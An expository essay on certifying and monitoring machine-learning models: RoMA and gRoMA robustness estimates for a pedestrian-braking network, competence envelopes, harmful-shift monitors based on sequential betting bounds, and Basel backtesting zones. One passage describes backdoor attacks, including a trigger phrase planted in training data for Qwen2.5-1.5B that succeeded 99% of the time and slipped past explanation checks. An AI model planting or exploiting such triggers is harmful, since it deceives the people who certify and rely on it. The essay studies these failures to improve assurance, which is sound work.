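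In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the mean was 0.499 and the standard deviation was 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is then 1.71 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4.4% of perturbed copies should be failures. (They print 1.741 and 4.1%, presumably from unrounded inputs.) For another image, the threshold was 3.71 standard deviations above the mean after the transformation, which gave a robustness score of 99.98%.

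Before the transformation, fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores. After it, RoMA returned a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. The remaining images have no score, and if they tend to be the difficult ones, an average over the rest overstates the network's robustness.

A certificate for a brake has to cover pedestrians in general, not one photograph. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, therefore draw a sample of images from one category, run RoMA on each, and average the scores. They bound the error of that average with Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent scores all lie within a range of width R, the chance that their average overstates the true one by t or more is at most

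exp(−2nt² / R²).

A small image classifier, tested on 100 images from each of ten categories, scored from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. The airplane test was easier than the others because every picture showed an Airbus A320-200, a type that also appears in the training data.

The error bound is weaker than it looks. A robustness score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the range R should be 1. With 100 images and the 5-point error that Levy and colleagues allowed, the formula then bounds the error probability at exp(−0.5), or 61%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. They reported error probabilities below 0.16% because they set R from the data, at five standard deviations on either side. Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that no score can fall outside, and a range estimated from 100 scores doesn't meet that requirement.

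gRoMA also skips every image that the network gets wrong before anyone perturbs it. The classifier in the experiment got 6.3% of ordinary test images wrong, many times more than the failures that gRoMA attributed to perturbation. A pedestrian whom the brake misses in perfect weather would not count against the certificate at all, so an authority would have to set a separate limit for those misses.

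### The braking case

In their case study, Levy and Perl divide the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour among three disturbances: glare from the sun or headlights, scratches or other damage to the lens, and thermal noise from an ageing sensor. Each has a weight ω for how often the car meets it, and the weighted failure rates must stay within the limit:

ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ 10⁻⁹.

They give thermal noise a weight of 1, because it is always present, but describe the other weights only as high or low. With invented weights, a budget could look like this:

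| Disturbance | Share of driving time | Permitted failures per hour while it lasts | Share of the limit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal noise | 100% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 50% |
| Glare | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 25% |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% |

This is a sensible way to turn one very small failure rate into targets engineers can work on. A rare condition can be allowed a higher failure rate than one that is always present, and a network that misses only its glare target needs retraining only on glare.

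The developer would then collect images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, run gRoMA on them, and compare the resulting upper bound with the limit. Levy and Perl tested no network and report no failure rate. They call the case study a structured proof of concept and list a trial on a real system as future work. In their conclusion, they nevertheless write that the procedure produced a concrete certificate for a braking system, which goes beyond what they did.

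Another problem is that the limit is per hour, but RoMA measures failures per perturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every missed image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 10⁻¹⁴. That is too strict, since one missed image delays braking by only a thirtieth of a second. But errors in successive images aren't independent, because a scratch that hides a pedestrian in one image will probably hide the same pedestrian in the next. To convert one rate into the other, which Levy and Perl don't do, an engineer has to know how long errors last and how often someone is in the car's path.

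### How far sampling can reach

By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. A million test cars driving an hour a day would need more than eight years, and the developer would have to restart the test after every material update.

Simulation is much faster. Levy and Katz ran 10 million perturbed images through a small network in 37 minutes, and at that speed three billion would take about eight days. But testing three billion perturbed images is not equivalent to driving for three billion hours. Testing against a limit of 10⁻¹⁴ failures per image would take the same equipment more than 2,000 years.

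Hoeffding's inequality needs far more data still. Levy and Perl write that it lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99% confidence, but they don't do the calculation. With R = 1 and an error no larger than the limit, it is

n = ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images,

or about 73,000 years at a million images a second.

A certificate at this level therefore has to rest on the fitted normal distribution. The chance of exceeding a value falls to one in a billion about 6 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 1,000 samples is usually only a little over 3 standard deviations above it. The fit has to be extrapolated beyond the samples, where small errors have large effects on the estimated failure rate. If the true standard deviation is 4% larger than the estimate, an ordinary sampling error with 1,000 samples, the failure rate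 is four times as high as certified.

Misjudging the shape of the score distribution does more damage than misjudging its width. Suppose one perturbation in 100,000 produces a pattern that the network classifies as empty road. A sample of 1,000 will miss it 99% of the time, and the sampled scores may look normally distributed, even though the true failure rate is 10,000 times the limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system. The normality test offers little protection because RoMA treats the absence of a detected deviation as evidence that there is none, which is the same reasoning as the proven-harm rule.

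The best evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compares it with an algorithm called Exact Count. Exact Count keeps splitting the input space until each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe volume. On six small artificial networks, RoMA came within 1 percentage point of the exact answer. But these networks failed on between 10.6% and 95.4% of inputs. For the network with the lowest rate, RoMA estimated 9.64%.

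They also tried five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, each with around 300 neurons. Exact Count had not finished any of them after 24 hours. RoMA took between 10 and 16 minutes per network and returned robustness scores from 97.21% to 99.18%, but there were no exact figures to check them against. Levy and Perl mistakenly write as if RoMA had matched exact answers on these networks. The agreement on the artificial networks shows that RoMA can estimate common failures, but an error of 1 percentage point is 10 million times the proposed limit for the brake.

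Levy, Ashrov and Katz found a similar result for typing errors, which they simulated by replacing single characters in sentences. The language models' confidence scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation, but the estimated robustness of two models was still close to the figures from trying every replacement (94.44% against 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%). Again, these failures happen about 6% of the time.

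If the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl would withhold the certificate. They suggest either counting every case or narrowing the range of inputs until the scores become normal. Counting every case is infeasible for a large network. Narrowing the range undermines the separation that motivates the proposal, because the authority chose the range to match what cars encounter on the road, and the range would now change to suit a statistical test. Levy and Perl would mark the excluded conditions as uncertified, but the car will still encounter them.

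The certificate also assumes that disturbances occur at random. If one permitted disturbance in a trillion fools the network, the network easily meets a limit of one in a billion, but an attacker can search for that disturbance and use it every time. Levy and Perl explicitly exclude attacks, and they also exclude conditions outside the stated range, such as heavy snow if the authority listed only glare, scratches and noise. For those conditions they want a monitor in the car that detects when the range has been exceeded and triggers a fallback. This is a manoeuvre that brings the car to the safest state it can reach. Safety in snow then depends on the monitor, which the certificate doesn't cover.

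The case for having an authority set the limit still stands, because the first stage works with any sound measurement in the second. An authority could require, for instance, that the network miss a pedestrian in no more than one in 100,000 images with simulated glare. About 300,000 independent images without a miss would show at 95% confidence that the network meets this limit, with no need to assume a bell curve.

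### The competence envelope

In Levy and Perl's scheme the range of inputs is a decision. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, try to measure instead where a model stops being reliable. They define a "competence envelope", the set of operating conditions under which both the model's predictions and its explanations stay within tolerance. The conditions vary along four axes:

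- drift, when incoming data no longer resemble the training data;
- scarcity, when there were too few training examples;
- contamination, when someone or something has corrupted the data;
- resource degradation, when the model runs in compressed form, with little memory or with part of its sensor input missing.

An explanation here is a profile of how strongly each input feature influences the model's answers. Shakhovska and colleagues measure how far this profile has moved from a reference profile, where 0 means no change, and allow up to 0.20. They also have the model give a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time, and they require the actual rate, called coverage, to be at least 88%.

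The main experiment by Shakhovska and colleagues used 30,066 Telegram messages from channels reporting on war, and the model had to predict which messages people would forward most. With 2,400 training messages from January, coverage fell from 93% in January to 82% in May. Training on just 300 messages lowered January coverage only slightly, to 91%, but it moved the explanation profile by 0.33, well over the limit. Compression also affected the explanations first. After the researchers deleted the smallest 70% of the model's weights, coverage in March was still 88%, but the profile had moved by 0.26.

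They conclude that each check catches failures that the other misses. This follows partly from the set-up, because they did not retrain the model after January. Its weights, and therefore its explanation profile, were the same every month, so the explanation check could not have reacted to drift.

### Two networks that no output test can tell apart

The theoretical core of the paper is a separation theorem. Suppose a network gives each image x a score s(x) and the car brakes if the score is above zero. Now add an input v that is zero in all the certification data, for example a signal that a sensor sends only when it overheats. A second network is identical except that it gives this input a weight W:

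s′(x) = s(x) + W · v(x).

As long as v is zero, the two networks produce the same output on every image. They therefore have the same accuracy, the same coverage and the same value for any other figure that an assessor can calculate from the inputs, correct answers and outputs. More certification data of the same kind would not tell them apart. When a sensor overheats, v becomes 1. If the first network then scores a pedestrian at +3 and brakes, the second, with W = −8, scores the same pedestrian at −5 and drives on.

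Shakhovska and colleagues built such a pair for an artificial classification problem. Both models were 82.4% accurate during certification. Once the dormant input became active, the first stayed at 82.4% and the second fell to 40.9%. The researchers also proved a version of the result for nearly dormant inputs, where the models' outputs differ slightly during certification.

The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not that deployed models usually contain a dormant input. Real counterparts include a backdoor that an attacker plants in the training data and a sensor channel that is silent in normal operation. The theorem also covers only evidence from the certification conditions. Shakhovska and colleagues infer that, under these constraints, nobody can certify a model against this kind of fault before release without access to its internals. A tester who goes outside those conditions,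 by heating the sensor or feeding the network an image with v = 1, will see the fault in the outputs without reading the weights, but has to think of trying this first. RoMA would disturb v along with the other inputs, but only by up to 0.04, which with a weight of 8 shifts the score by at most 0.32.

Inspecting the model's internals can also miss a failure. In one experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare phrase in up to 80% of the training messages labelled as widely forwarded. An attacker could then make the model misread other messages by adding the phrase, and the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. Accuracy on validation data containing the same phrase improved from 73% to 89%. The explanation profile rose with the attack, but only from 0.10 to 0.18. That is below the team's own limit of 0.20, so the compromised model would have kept its certificate.

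Shakhovska and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. When 20% of one class of training messages contained the trigger phrase, the attack worked 99% of the time. Coverage on clean text stayed normal, and the explanation check also missed the trigger because the clean texts never contained it. They report this as a limit of their method. Someone assessing a brake therefore has reason to test unusual inputs deliberately, whether they look at outputs or explanations.

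### Two stressors at once

Levy and Perl's risk budget has one term for each disturbance, but disturbances overlap. Thermal noise is always there, and low sun sometimes falls on a scratched lens. Shakhovska and colleagues propose a formula for the margin that remains under two stressors of strength σ and ρ:

g = g₀ − aσ − bρ − cσρ.

Here g₀ is the margin without stress, and a and b are the costs of each stressor alone. The last term is the interaction, the extra cost of having both. The model is inside its envelope as long as g is not negative. With invented values of g₀ = 0.10, a = 0.08, b = 0.06 and c = 0.10, the margins are:

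| Stress | Without interaction (c = 0) | With interaction (c = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.6 alone | +0.052 | +0.052 |
| ρ = 0.6 alone | +0.064 | +0.064 |
| Both at 0.6 | +0.016 | −0.020 |

With both stressors applied, their separate effects leave a margin of 0.10 − 0.048 − 0.036 = 0.016, and their interaction subtracts another 0.10 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, which brings the margin to −0.020. Testing one stressor at a time would show comfortable margins and miss this failure.

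Shakhovska and colleagues expected such interactions but found hardly any. They fitted an equation of the same form to the error rate under scarce and mislabelled training data. The estimate of c was −0.03 for the Telegram messages, −0.03 for a set of Reddit posts about climate and +0.03 for a medical data set. They interpreted all three as indistinguishable from zero, but the interval for Reddit lies just below zero, which would make the combined effect slightly milder than the sum of the separate effects.

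The effects of two stresses can add up even when neither amplifies the other. On the Telegram data, the error rate was 20.9% with 4,000 correctly labelled messages. It rose to 29.8% when the number of messages was cut to 300, and to 32.9% when 30% of the labels were corrupted instead. Both changes together gave 38.4%, somewhat less than the 41.8% expected from adding the two increases. With a tolerance of 35%, the model would pass each test separately but fail the combined one.

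These estimates come from text and medical classifiers with poor training data, and they may not carry over to a camera. Scratches scatter light, so glare on a scratched lens could well be worse than the separate effects of glare and scratches added together. That combination needs its own term in the risk budget. Under the invented shares of driving time above, a car meets both conditions 0.05% of the time if they occur independently. If the brake fails once per million hours of driving in that combination, it uses up half of the total limit.

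## A classifier watched in use: ignoring harmless change and alarming on harm

A certificate for a braking network covers only the conditions anticipated before release. Once a model is in use, its operator can also check it against live data, which will eventually differ from the test data. Statisticians have developed methods for this mainly for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as fraudulent and genuine payments. An operator who later learns the right answers can easily count the model's errors, but it is harder to decide when a rise in errors is large and certain enough to justify an alarm.

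### Change without harm

The simplest monitor looks for any difference between live data and training data. It works without knowing the correct answers, but on a busy service it will nearly always find a difference. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives an example where such an alarm would be useless. The data form two round clusters, one for each category, with centres four standard deviations apart. The first category makes up 70% of cases in training but only 30% in live use. A model with its boundary halfway between the clusters gets 2.3% of each category wrong, so its overall error stays at 2.3% however the mix changes.

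When the centres are only two standard deviations apart, a change in the mix can do harm. In one simulation, the first category makes up 25% of the training data, and the best possible model has an error of about 13%. If that share rises to 75% in live use, the error doubles to 26%. If it falls to 10%, the error drops to about 9%, so a monitor that reacted to the new mix would raise an alarm about an improvement.

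Such monitors can also miss harmful changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried conformal test martingales, a method that ranks each new case by how unusual it is among all the cases so far and raises an alarm when unusual cases pile up. The method did not detect a harmful shift that had happened before monitoring began, because the live cases all resembled one another. Under slow drift, its readings were similar whether the drift was harmless or harmful. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how new cases join the comparison pool after a shift and make later cases look typical. Comparing every case with a fixed reference set avoids this, but the monitor still responds to change whether or not it is harmful.

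### The alarm line

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test the error rate directly. Their null hypothesis is that the live error is at most the baseline error plus the tolerance:

H₀: R_live ≤ R_base + ε, against H₁: R_live > R_base + ε.

R can be the plain error rate or any other loss with a fixed maximum, such as one that counts some mistakes more heavily. The test uses bounds on both rates.

1. Compute an upper bound U on the baseline error from a labelled test set.
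2. Add the tolerance ε. The sum is the alarm line.
3. After each live case whose right answer is known, compute a lower bound L on the live error.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as L > U + ε.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life is at most 5%. Because the monitor follows the proven-harm rule, the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is within tolerance.

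Suppose a model gets 9% of 1,000 test cases wrong, which gives an upper bound of about 11% on its true baseline error. With a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor raises an alarm when live error passes 16%. If the true baseline error is 10%, any live error above 15% is already a failure, but the monitor isn't designed to detect failures between 15% and 16%. A larger test set would narrow that gap.

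### Why an ordinary test does not survive repetition

An ordinary 97.5% lower bound is wrong 2.5% of the time if the operator computes it once, on a number of cases fixed in advance. But monitors run every day. If the live error sat exactly on the line and the operator tested each day's cases separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days would be 1 − 0.975³⁰, or 53%. Pooling all the cases so far makes this chance grow more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data, but it still grows. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a trap, because a fixed-sample test repeated without end eventually raises a false alarm even if the model is perfectly stable.

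Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem on simulated yes-or-no data with a true rate of 60%. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time recomputing an ordinary 90% lower bound as the data grew to 1,000 cases. The share of runs in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon passed the intended 10%.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the looks, with half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. If the total is 10%, the twentieth look's share is only about one in ten million, and by then the bound no longer tightens as data arrive. Dividing the error more evenly helps, but in the paper's comparison the bound was still looser than one designed for continuous use.

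Such a bound is easiest to understand as a bet, the approach that Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, take. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets that the live error is above the 16% line. After each case, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(z − 0.16),

where z is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.3, an error multiplies the money by 1.252 and a correct answer by 0.952. If the true error is exactly 16%, the average factor is 0.16 × 1.252 + 0.84 × 0.952 = 1, so the game is fair. If the error is lower, the gambler loses on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money *ever* reaches 40 dollars to 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The operator can look after every case and raise the alarm when the money reaches 40.

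The same game, played by one gambler for each possible error rate, gives a lower bound on the error rate. The bound is the lowest rate whose gambler hasn't yet reached 40 dollars. Podkopaev and Ramdas use this kind of bound when the live error is constant. When it drifts, they use a related bound on the average error so far.

### What the test caught

In their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas set a tolerance of 5 points and used 1,000 baseline cases, which left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points. They fed in up to 2,000 live cases in batches of 50 and repeated each setting 250 times. Bounds that adapt to how much the losses vary detected more harmful shifts, and detected them sooner, than Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the worst case.

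They also trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. They set a tolerance of 10 points and did 50 runs per distortion. The distortions included blur, a zigzag line drawn across the digit and a shift of the digit within the frame. Only the shift was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest of the three to a person, so an engineer judging by eye would have worried about the wrong distortions.

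A third experiment added fog to photographs. The model returned a set of possible labels, designed to contain the right one at least 90% of the time, and a 5-point drop in that rate counted as harmful. Of three strengths of fog, only the heaviest consistently triggered the alarm. Fog did less damage when the researchers had the model return larger sets, so whether the alarm goes off depends on how the operator uses the model as well as on the fog.

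### The price of looking at any time

Return to the line at 16% and suppose the live error is 20% from the first day. An ordinary 97.5% bound reaches the line when

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / n) = 0.04,

which gives n ≈ 385 labelled cases. The gambler needs longer. With λ = 0.3, the logarithm of the money grows on average by 0.2 × ln 1.252 + 0.8 × ln 0.952 ≈ 0.0056 per case, and reaching 40 dollars takes ln 40 / 0.0056, or about 660 cases.

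That assumes a bet well suited to an error of 20%, which the operator doesn't know in advance. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, give a general formula that needs no such tuning. For roughly normal data with standard deviation σ, the interval after t cases extends

1.7σ × √((ln ln 2t + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t)

each way. Here σ is 0.4, and α = 0.05 leaves 2.5% on each side.

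| Bound | Typical number of labelled cases before the alarm | How often the operator may look |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary normal bound | 385 | once, at a number fixed in advance |
| Bet suited to a 20% error | about 660 | after every case |
| General formula | about 1,700 | after every case |

Continuous monitoring therefore needs 1.7 to 4.5 times as many labelled cases here. The extra labelling is much less of a burden when the failure is serious. If the live error is 30%, the same gambler reaches 40 dollars after about 110 cases.

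### A long good record delays the alarm

When the live error can drift, the test compares the line with the average error since monitoring began. Suppose a model has handled 10,000 cases at an error of 10%, and the error then jumps to 20%. After m more cases, the average is

(1,000 + 0.2m) / (10,000 + m),

which reaches 16% only when m = 15,000. At 500 labelled cases a day, that takes 30 days, and the lower bound crosses the line later still. The delay is one and a half times the length of the good record, so after 100,000 good cases it would be 150,000. A model that has worked well for years could fail for years before its average showed it.

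Betting has the same weakness if the size of the bet never changes. During the 10,000 good cases, the gambler loses about 2% of the remaining money per case and has almost nothing left when the error jumps. Winning it back and reaching 40 dollars would take almost 40,000 cases. Timans and colleagues let the bet depend on past results, so a gambler can bet very little while the model is doing well. But according to *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, one such rule, ONS, is designed to match the best constant bet in hindsight, which is a poor target if the shift comes late.

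Change-point detection solves the problem by looking for the moment when the error rate changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one way to do this, which is to start a new test with every case and raise an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. The test that starts just after the error rate jumps leaves out the earlier good results, which would otherwise delay the alarm.

With so many tests running, a false alarm will come eventually. The operator gives up the 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life and instead sets a minimum average time to a false alarm. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, that average is at least 1/δ cases. To guarantee an average of at least 100,000 cases, or 200 days in the example, each gambler has to reach 100,000 dollars instead of 40. If the error rate jumps to 20%, that takes about 2,100 cases, so the alarm comes roughly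 four days after the jump, however long the model had worked well before.

Shekhar and Ramdas compare two intervals for the error rate, one computed forwards from the first case and one computed backwards from the latest. After a change, the first stays near the old error rate and the second moves to the new one, and the alarm sounds when they no longer overlap. If each interval has an error probability of α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 1.5 cases. The bound on the expected delay does not grow with the length of the record, whereas with forward intervals alone it grows roughly with the square root of that length. In one simulated run, the average of the data rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 cases, and the alarm came 464 cases later. Halving the change roughly quadruples the delay.

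The version for harmful shifts responds to any increase in the loss. An operator who accepts some degradation would have to require the gap between the intervals to be at least as large as the tolerance. The method also estimates when the change began, though without a guarantee. This helps with a rollback, because the date may point to a particular update. Farran criticises existing monitors for treating the time of the alarm as the time of the change.

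*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), uses the running average to detect persistent degradation rather than momentary violations. That aim makes sense if a bad hour does little damage and the total number of errors over a fixed period matters, but it is a weak reason to average over the entire life of a model that stays in service for years.

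With language models, the change can start in more places. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prompts, the model itself, the documents it retrieves, its tools and the policy on what it refuses. Successive outputs can also depend on one another, so the paper suggests looking for a change in how each interaction depends on the earlier ones.

### When the right answers are missing

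All the error-rate tests described so far need labels, the right answers for live cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that in many fields labels arrive late or only for some cases. A bank may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have defaulted.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that predicts how wrong the first one is on each input. The second model can be inaccurate as long as it separates high-error cases from low-error ones reasonably well. The method uses labelled data from before deployment to choose two thresholds, one for what counts as a high error and one for the prediction above which a case is flagged. It picks the pair that catches the most high-error cases while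 keeping wrong flags below 20% of all flags. In live use, the monitor tracks the share of flagged cases, subtracts the share of wrong flags seen before deployment, and compares a lower bound on the result with an alarm line.

The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the share of wrongly flagged cases is no higher in live use than before deployment. In the researchers' tests, this condition was true only about half the time. The excess was usually small, often less than 1 percentage point, and they argue that it hardly matters in practice, but an operator without labels can't check this.

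Across thousands of artificial shifts in four data sets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The researchers also trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from single US states and applied them to other states and years. There the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. These tests counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts were probably tiny. The method's figures all come from the more sensitive of its two versions. That version's guarantee covers only the high-error cases that the second model flags. The stricter version's guarantee covers all high-error cases, but it detected no harmful shifts in one of the four data sets.

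The second model uses only the inputs, which seriously limits the monitor. Suppose a recession doubles the default rate among applicants who look the same on paper as before. The second model flags the same share of applications, so the monitor raises no alarm. The condition about wrong flags still holds, since more of the flagged cases are now errors, but it protects only against false alarms, not against a missed failure like this one.

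Zhang, Cai and colleagues keep a small number of true labels. A helper model, which may be a stronger language model, supplies artificial labels for the many cases that have none. The estimate of the live error is then

error on unlabelled cases according to the helper + (true error on labelled cases − error on the same cases according to the helper).

Suppose the model's error rate, measured against the helper's labels, is 15% on the unlabelled cases and 14% on the labelled ones. Its true error rate on the labelled cases is 20%. The estimate is then 15 + (20 − 14) = 21%. If the helper's labels understate the error, they do so by the same amount on both sets, on average, so the mistake cancels out. The false-alarm guarantee therefore holds even with a bad helper, provided the labelled cases are a fair sample of live cases at every step.

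Each step in the experiments had one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. On photographs with increasing noise, the average error passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled cases did so at about step 800. A label-free method by other researchers raised no alarm in the period. In a test on a small language model that answered questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only labelled cases did so at about step 530. The new method's average alarm came at step 509 with a small model as helper and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

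The gains are useful but modest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues generally allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, where many operators would want 5% or less, and a stricter limit would delay all the alarms. A weak helper can even make things worse, because adding and subtracting its judgements widens the range of possible values, and the bound has to allow for that. The researchers reduce this problem by weighting the helper by how well its recent judgements matched the true labels.

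Stress can weaken this method in two ways. Fog that confuses the monitored model may also confuse the helper. The labelled cases then correct the estimate, but the method loses most of its time savings. More seriously, stress may affect the labels themselves. If overworked staff label only the easy cases, the correction makes the model look better than it is, and the guarantee no longer applies. Labelling a small random sample of live cases, even when staff are busy, is probably more useful than a better helper. A label-free monitor can still provide an early warning, with critical alerts reserved for harm that the labelled sample confirms.

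### The number that the user supplies

All of these methods take the tolerance as given. Podkopaev and Ramdas used 5 points in some experiments and 10 in another, and Amoukou and colleagues used zero. These were experimental settings, not values calculated from the harm that errors cause, so an operator who copies them has not decided how much harm is acceptable.

The choice can matter more than the choice of method. With the same upper bound of 11% on the baseline error, a live error of 20% and the best bet for each line, the number of labelled cases before an alarm is:

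| Tolerance | Alarm line | Labelled cases before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 13% | about 190 |
| 5 points | 16% | about 660 |
| 8 points | 19% | about 11,500 |
| 10 points | 21% | no alarm, except by chance |

An operator could set two thresholds, one for a warning and one for a critical alert, much as bank supervisors use coloured zones, but would then have to justify two numbers instead of one.

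## Bank risk models: green, yellow and red zones, and the market shock of March 2020

Since the 1990s, bank supervisors have used two alarm thresholds for models that forecast trading losses. These statistical models estimate value at risk (VaR), the daily loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. A bank with a VaR of $50 million should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year.

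Banks use these models to work out how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they must hold against their trading positions. A model that understates risk saves the bank money, so supervisors need a check that doesn't depend on the bank's opinion of its own model. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national regulators turn into rules, introduced a check called backtesting. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) requires the bank to compare its result on each of the last 250 trading days with the VaR for that day. Each day with a loss larger than the VaR is an exception, and the bank reports the number of exceptions once a quarter. The bank knows its actual result every evening, so missing labels are not a problem here.

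The number of exceptions puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Yellow is a warning and red is a critical alert, but in both zones the bank can usually keep using the model if it holds more capital. To calculate that capital, the bank multiplies its risk estimate by a factor that grows with the number of exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Added to a factor of 3 (1996) | Current factor | Increase over green |
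|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | green | 0 | 1.50 | none |
| 5 | yellow | 0.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | yellow | 0.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | yellow | 0.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | yellow | 0.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | yellow | 0.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | red | 1.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the current factors. Its present version dates from January 2023 and calls the middle zone amber. The factors now apply to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, but the backtest still uses VaR. The penalties are almost the same in proportion as under the 1996 factors, which still applied to American banks in 2020.

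The add-ons follow from a rough calculation. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.13 times the 98% loss, so a factor of 3 has to rise by about 0.40 to make up the difference. For ten exceptions, or 96% coverage, the same calculation gives an add-on of 0.99, and the add-ons in between are within about 0.03 of the calculated values. Extreme losses are more common in real markets than the normal distribution implies. The Committee writes that this concern influenced the add-ons, but they differ little from the results of the normal-distribution calculation.

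### Where the boundaries come from

If the model is correct and the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. The probability of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. Adding the probabilities for zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more 10.8% of the time. It has ten or more about 0.03% of the time.

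Replacing 0.01 with a higher rate shows what happens to a faulty model. The percentages below follow from the Committee's own tables.

| Days the VaR really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage has, on average, twice as many exceptions as it should, but it still falls in the green zone 44% of the time. Coverage of 97% is a larger fault than it sounds, because if results are normally distributed, the VaR is about a fifth too low.

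The Committee started the yellow zone at five exceptions, the first count for which the probability of *that many or fewer* reaches 95% (it is 95.88%). Because five exceptions already count as yellow, a correct model enters the zone 10.8% of the time, although the 95% threshold might suggest less than 5%. Starting at six would have reduced this to 4.1%, but a model with 98% coverage would then have passed as green 62% of the time.

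More data would reduce both errors. But a test needs about 900 trading days, more than three and a half years, to tell 98% coverage from 99% with a false-alarm rate below 5% and an 80% chance of detection. By then the bank has probably changed its positions and its model. The short window also means that the test is repeated, and over ten separate years a correct model has a 68% chance of at least one false yellow.

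### What the yellow zone is for

No single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so the Committee rejected a simple pass mark. It wanted a middle zone where supervisors ask for more information before they act. The burden of proof differs between zones.

A count in the green zone gives little reason to investigate the bank's model, though it doesn't show that the model is right.

Under the 1996 rules, the supervisor should raise the factor for a bank in the yellow zone unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound. Useful evidence includes separate backtests for each trading unit, tests at other confidence levels and an explanation for every exception. The size of the losses also matters, because a loss just above VaR and one four times as large each count as one exception. The add-on rises within the zone because the evidence of a faulty model gets stronger quickly as exceptions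 accumulate. Five exceptions are 2.7 times as likely with 98% coverage as with a correct model, and nine are 44 times as likely.

In the red zone, the supervisor presumes the model is faulty, raises the factor by 1 and requires the bank to start improving the model immediately.

The 1996 rules sort the causes of exceptions into four groups:

- The bank's systems record positions wrongly or contain a calculation error. The add-on should apply.
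- The model is too coarse, for example because it leaves out a risk. The add-on should apply if this happens more often than at other banks.
- The bank was unlucky, or markets moved in a way the model didn't anticipate. The Committee expects some of this with any model.
- The bank changed its positions during the day, or some other income event occurred. The supervisor should consider the add-on.

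The third group covers both bad luck and markets that have become more volatile than the model assumes. Bad luck is part of the 1% that a correct model is allowed to miss, but a more volatile market will keep producing exceptions until someone updates the model. The Committee wrote that a "major regime shift" might produce many exceptions for a single reason. In that case, a supervisor could simply tell the bank to update its model as fast as possible. The Committee wanted to limit this leniency to the most extraordinary circumstances.

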